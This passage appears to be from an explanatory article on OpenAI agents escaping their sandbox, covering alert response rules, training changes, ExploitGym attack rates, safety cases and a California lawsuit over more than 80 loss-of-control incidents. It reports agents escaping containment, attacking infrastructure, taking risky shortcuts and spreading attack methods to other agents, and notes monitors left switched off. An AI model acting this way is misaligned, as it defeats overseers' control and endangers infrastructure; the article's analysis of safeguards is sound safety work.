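Someone also has to act on the alert. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders must pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. In July, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages on the main message board in its first three hours, or about 200 every half hour. California alleges that OpenAI detected the agent's escape in September within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened.

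OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely instead of trying riskier methods, and for distrusting instructions from agents without authority. This addresses the cause more directly than a stronger sandbox does. But OpenAI admits that acceptable shortcuts are hard to distinguish from unacceptable ones, because users sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut. As with other learned rules, training can only make bad behavior rarer.

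Safeguards that make attacks rarer may not be enough when agents share what they find. OpenAI reports that the standard instructions and software around its ChatGPT models can reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in 100 would attack without these safeguards. Among 20,000 agents, that would be 200 attackers, and a hundredfold reduction would leave two. If either of them can post its method where the other agents will read it, those agents may attack too.

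### Combining the safeguards

Developers could combine alignment training, containment and monitoring in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a training run, they would have to make this argument before the run begins. If three safeguards each fail one time in 100, independently of one another, all three fail together one time in a million.

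Developers can multiply the failure probabilities of several safeguards only if the safeguards fail independently, which they do not if one decision can disable several at once. In July, OpenAI had left off both its production filters and its chain-of-thought monitors for an internal test, so agents that got past the sandbox met neither. OpenAI's incident report recommends overlapping and independent controls for this reason. In a safety case, developers would have to state which safeguards are switched on and why they should fail separately, but the case can still rest on a false description of the sandbox. Outside reviewers who can test the system have a better chance of finding such an error than reviewers who see only the safety case.

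### The lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state says OpenAI told its investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 incidents public. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report based on NBC News, adds that the state calls the threat foreseeable in its complaint and accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs.

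If the case goes to trial, the court may have to decide how much a designer must be able to foresee to be held responsible. OpenAI could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular attack, which is probably true. California could answer that the company knew its agents had escaped their confinement before and kept running them.

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000, about half the value of METR's free use of the models. The court could count violations differently, and the injunction California also wants could do more than the penalties to change how OpenAI confines its agents.
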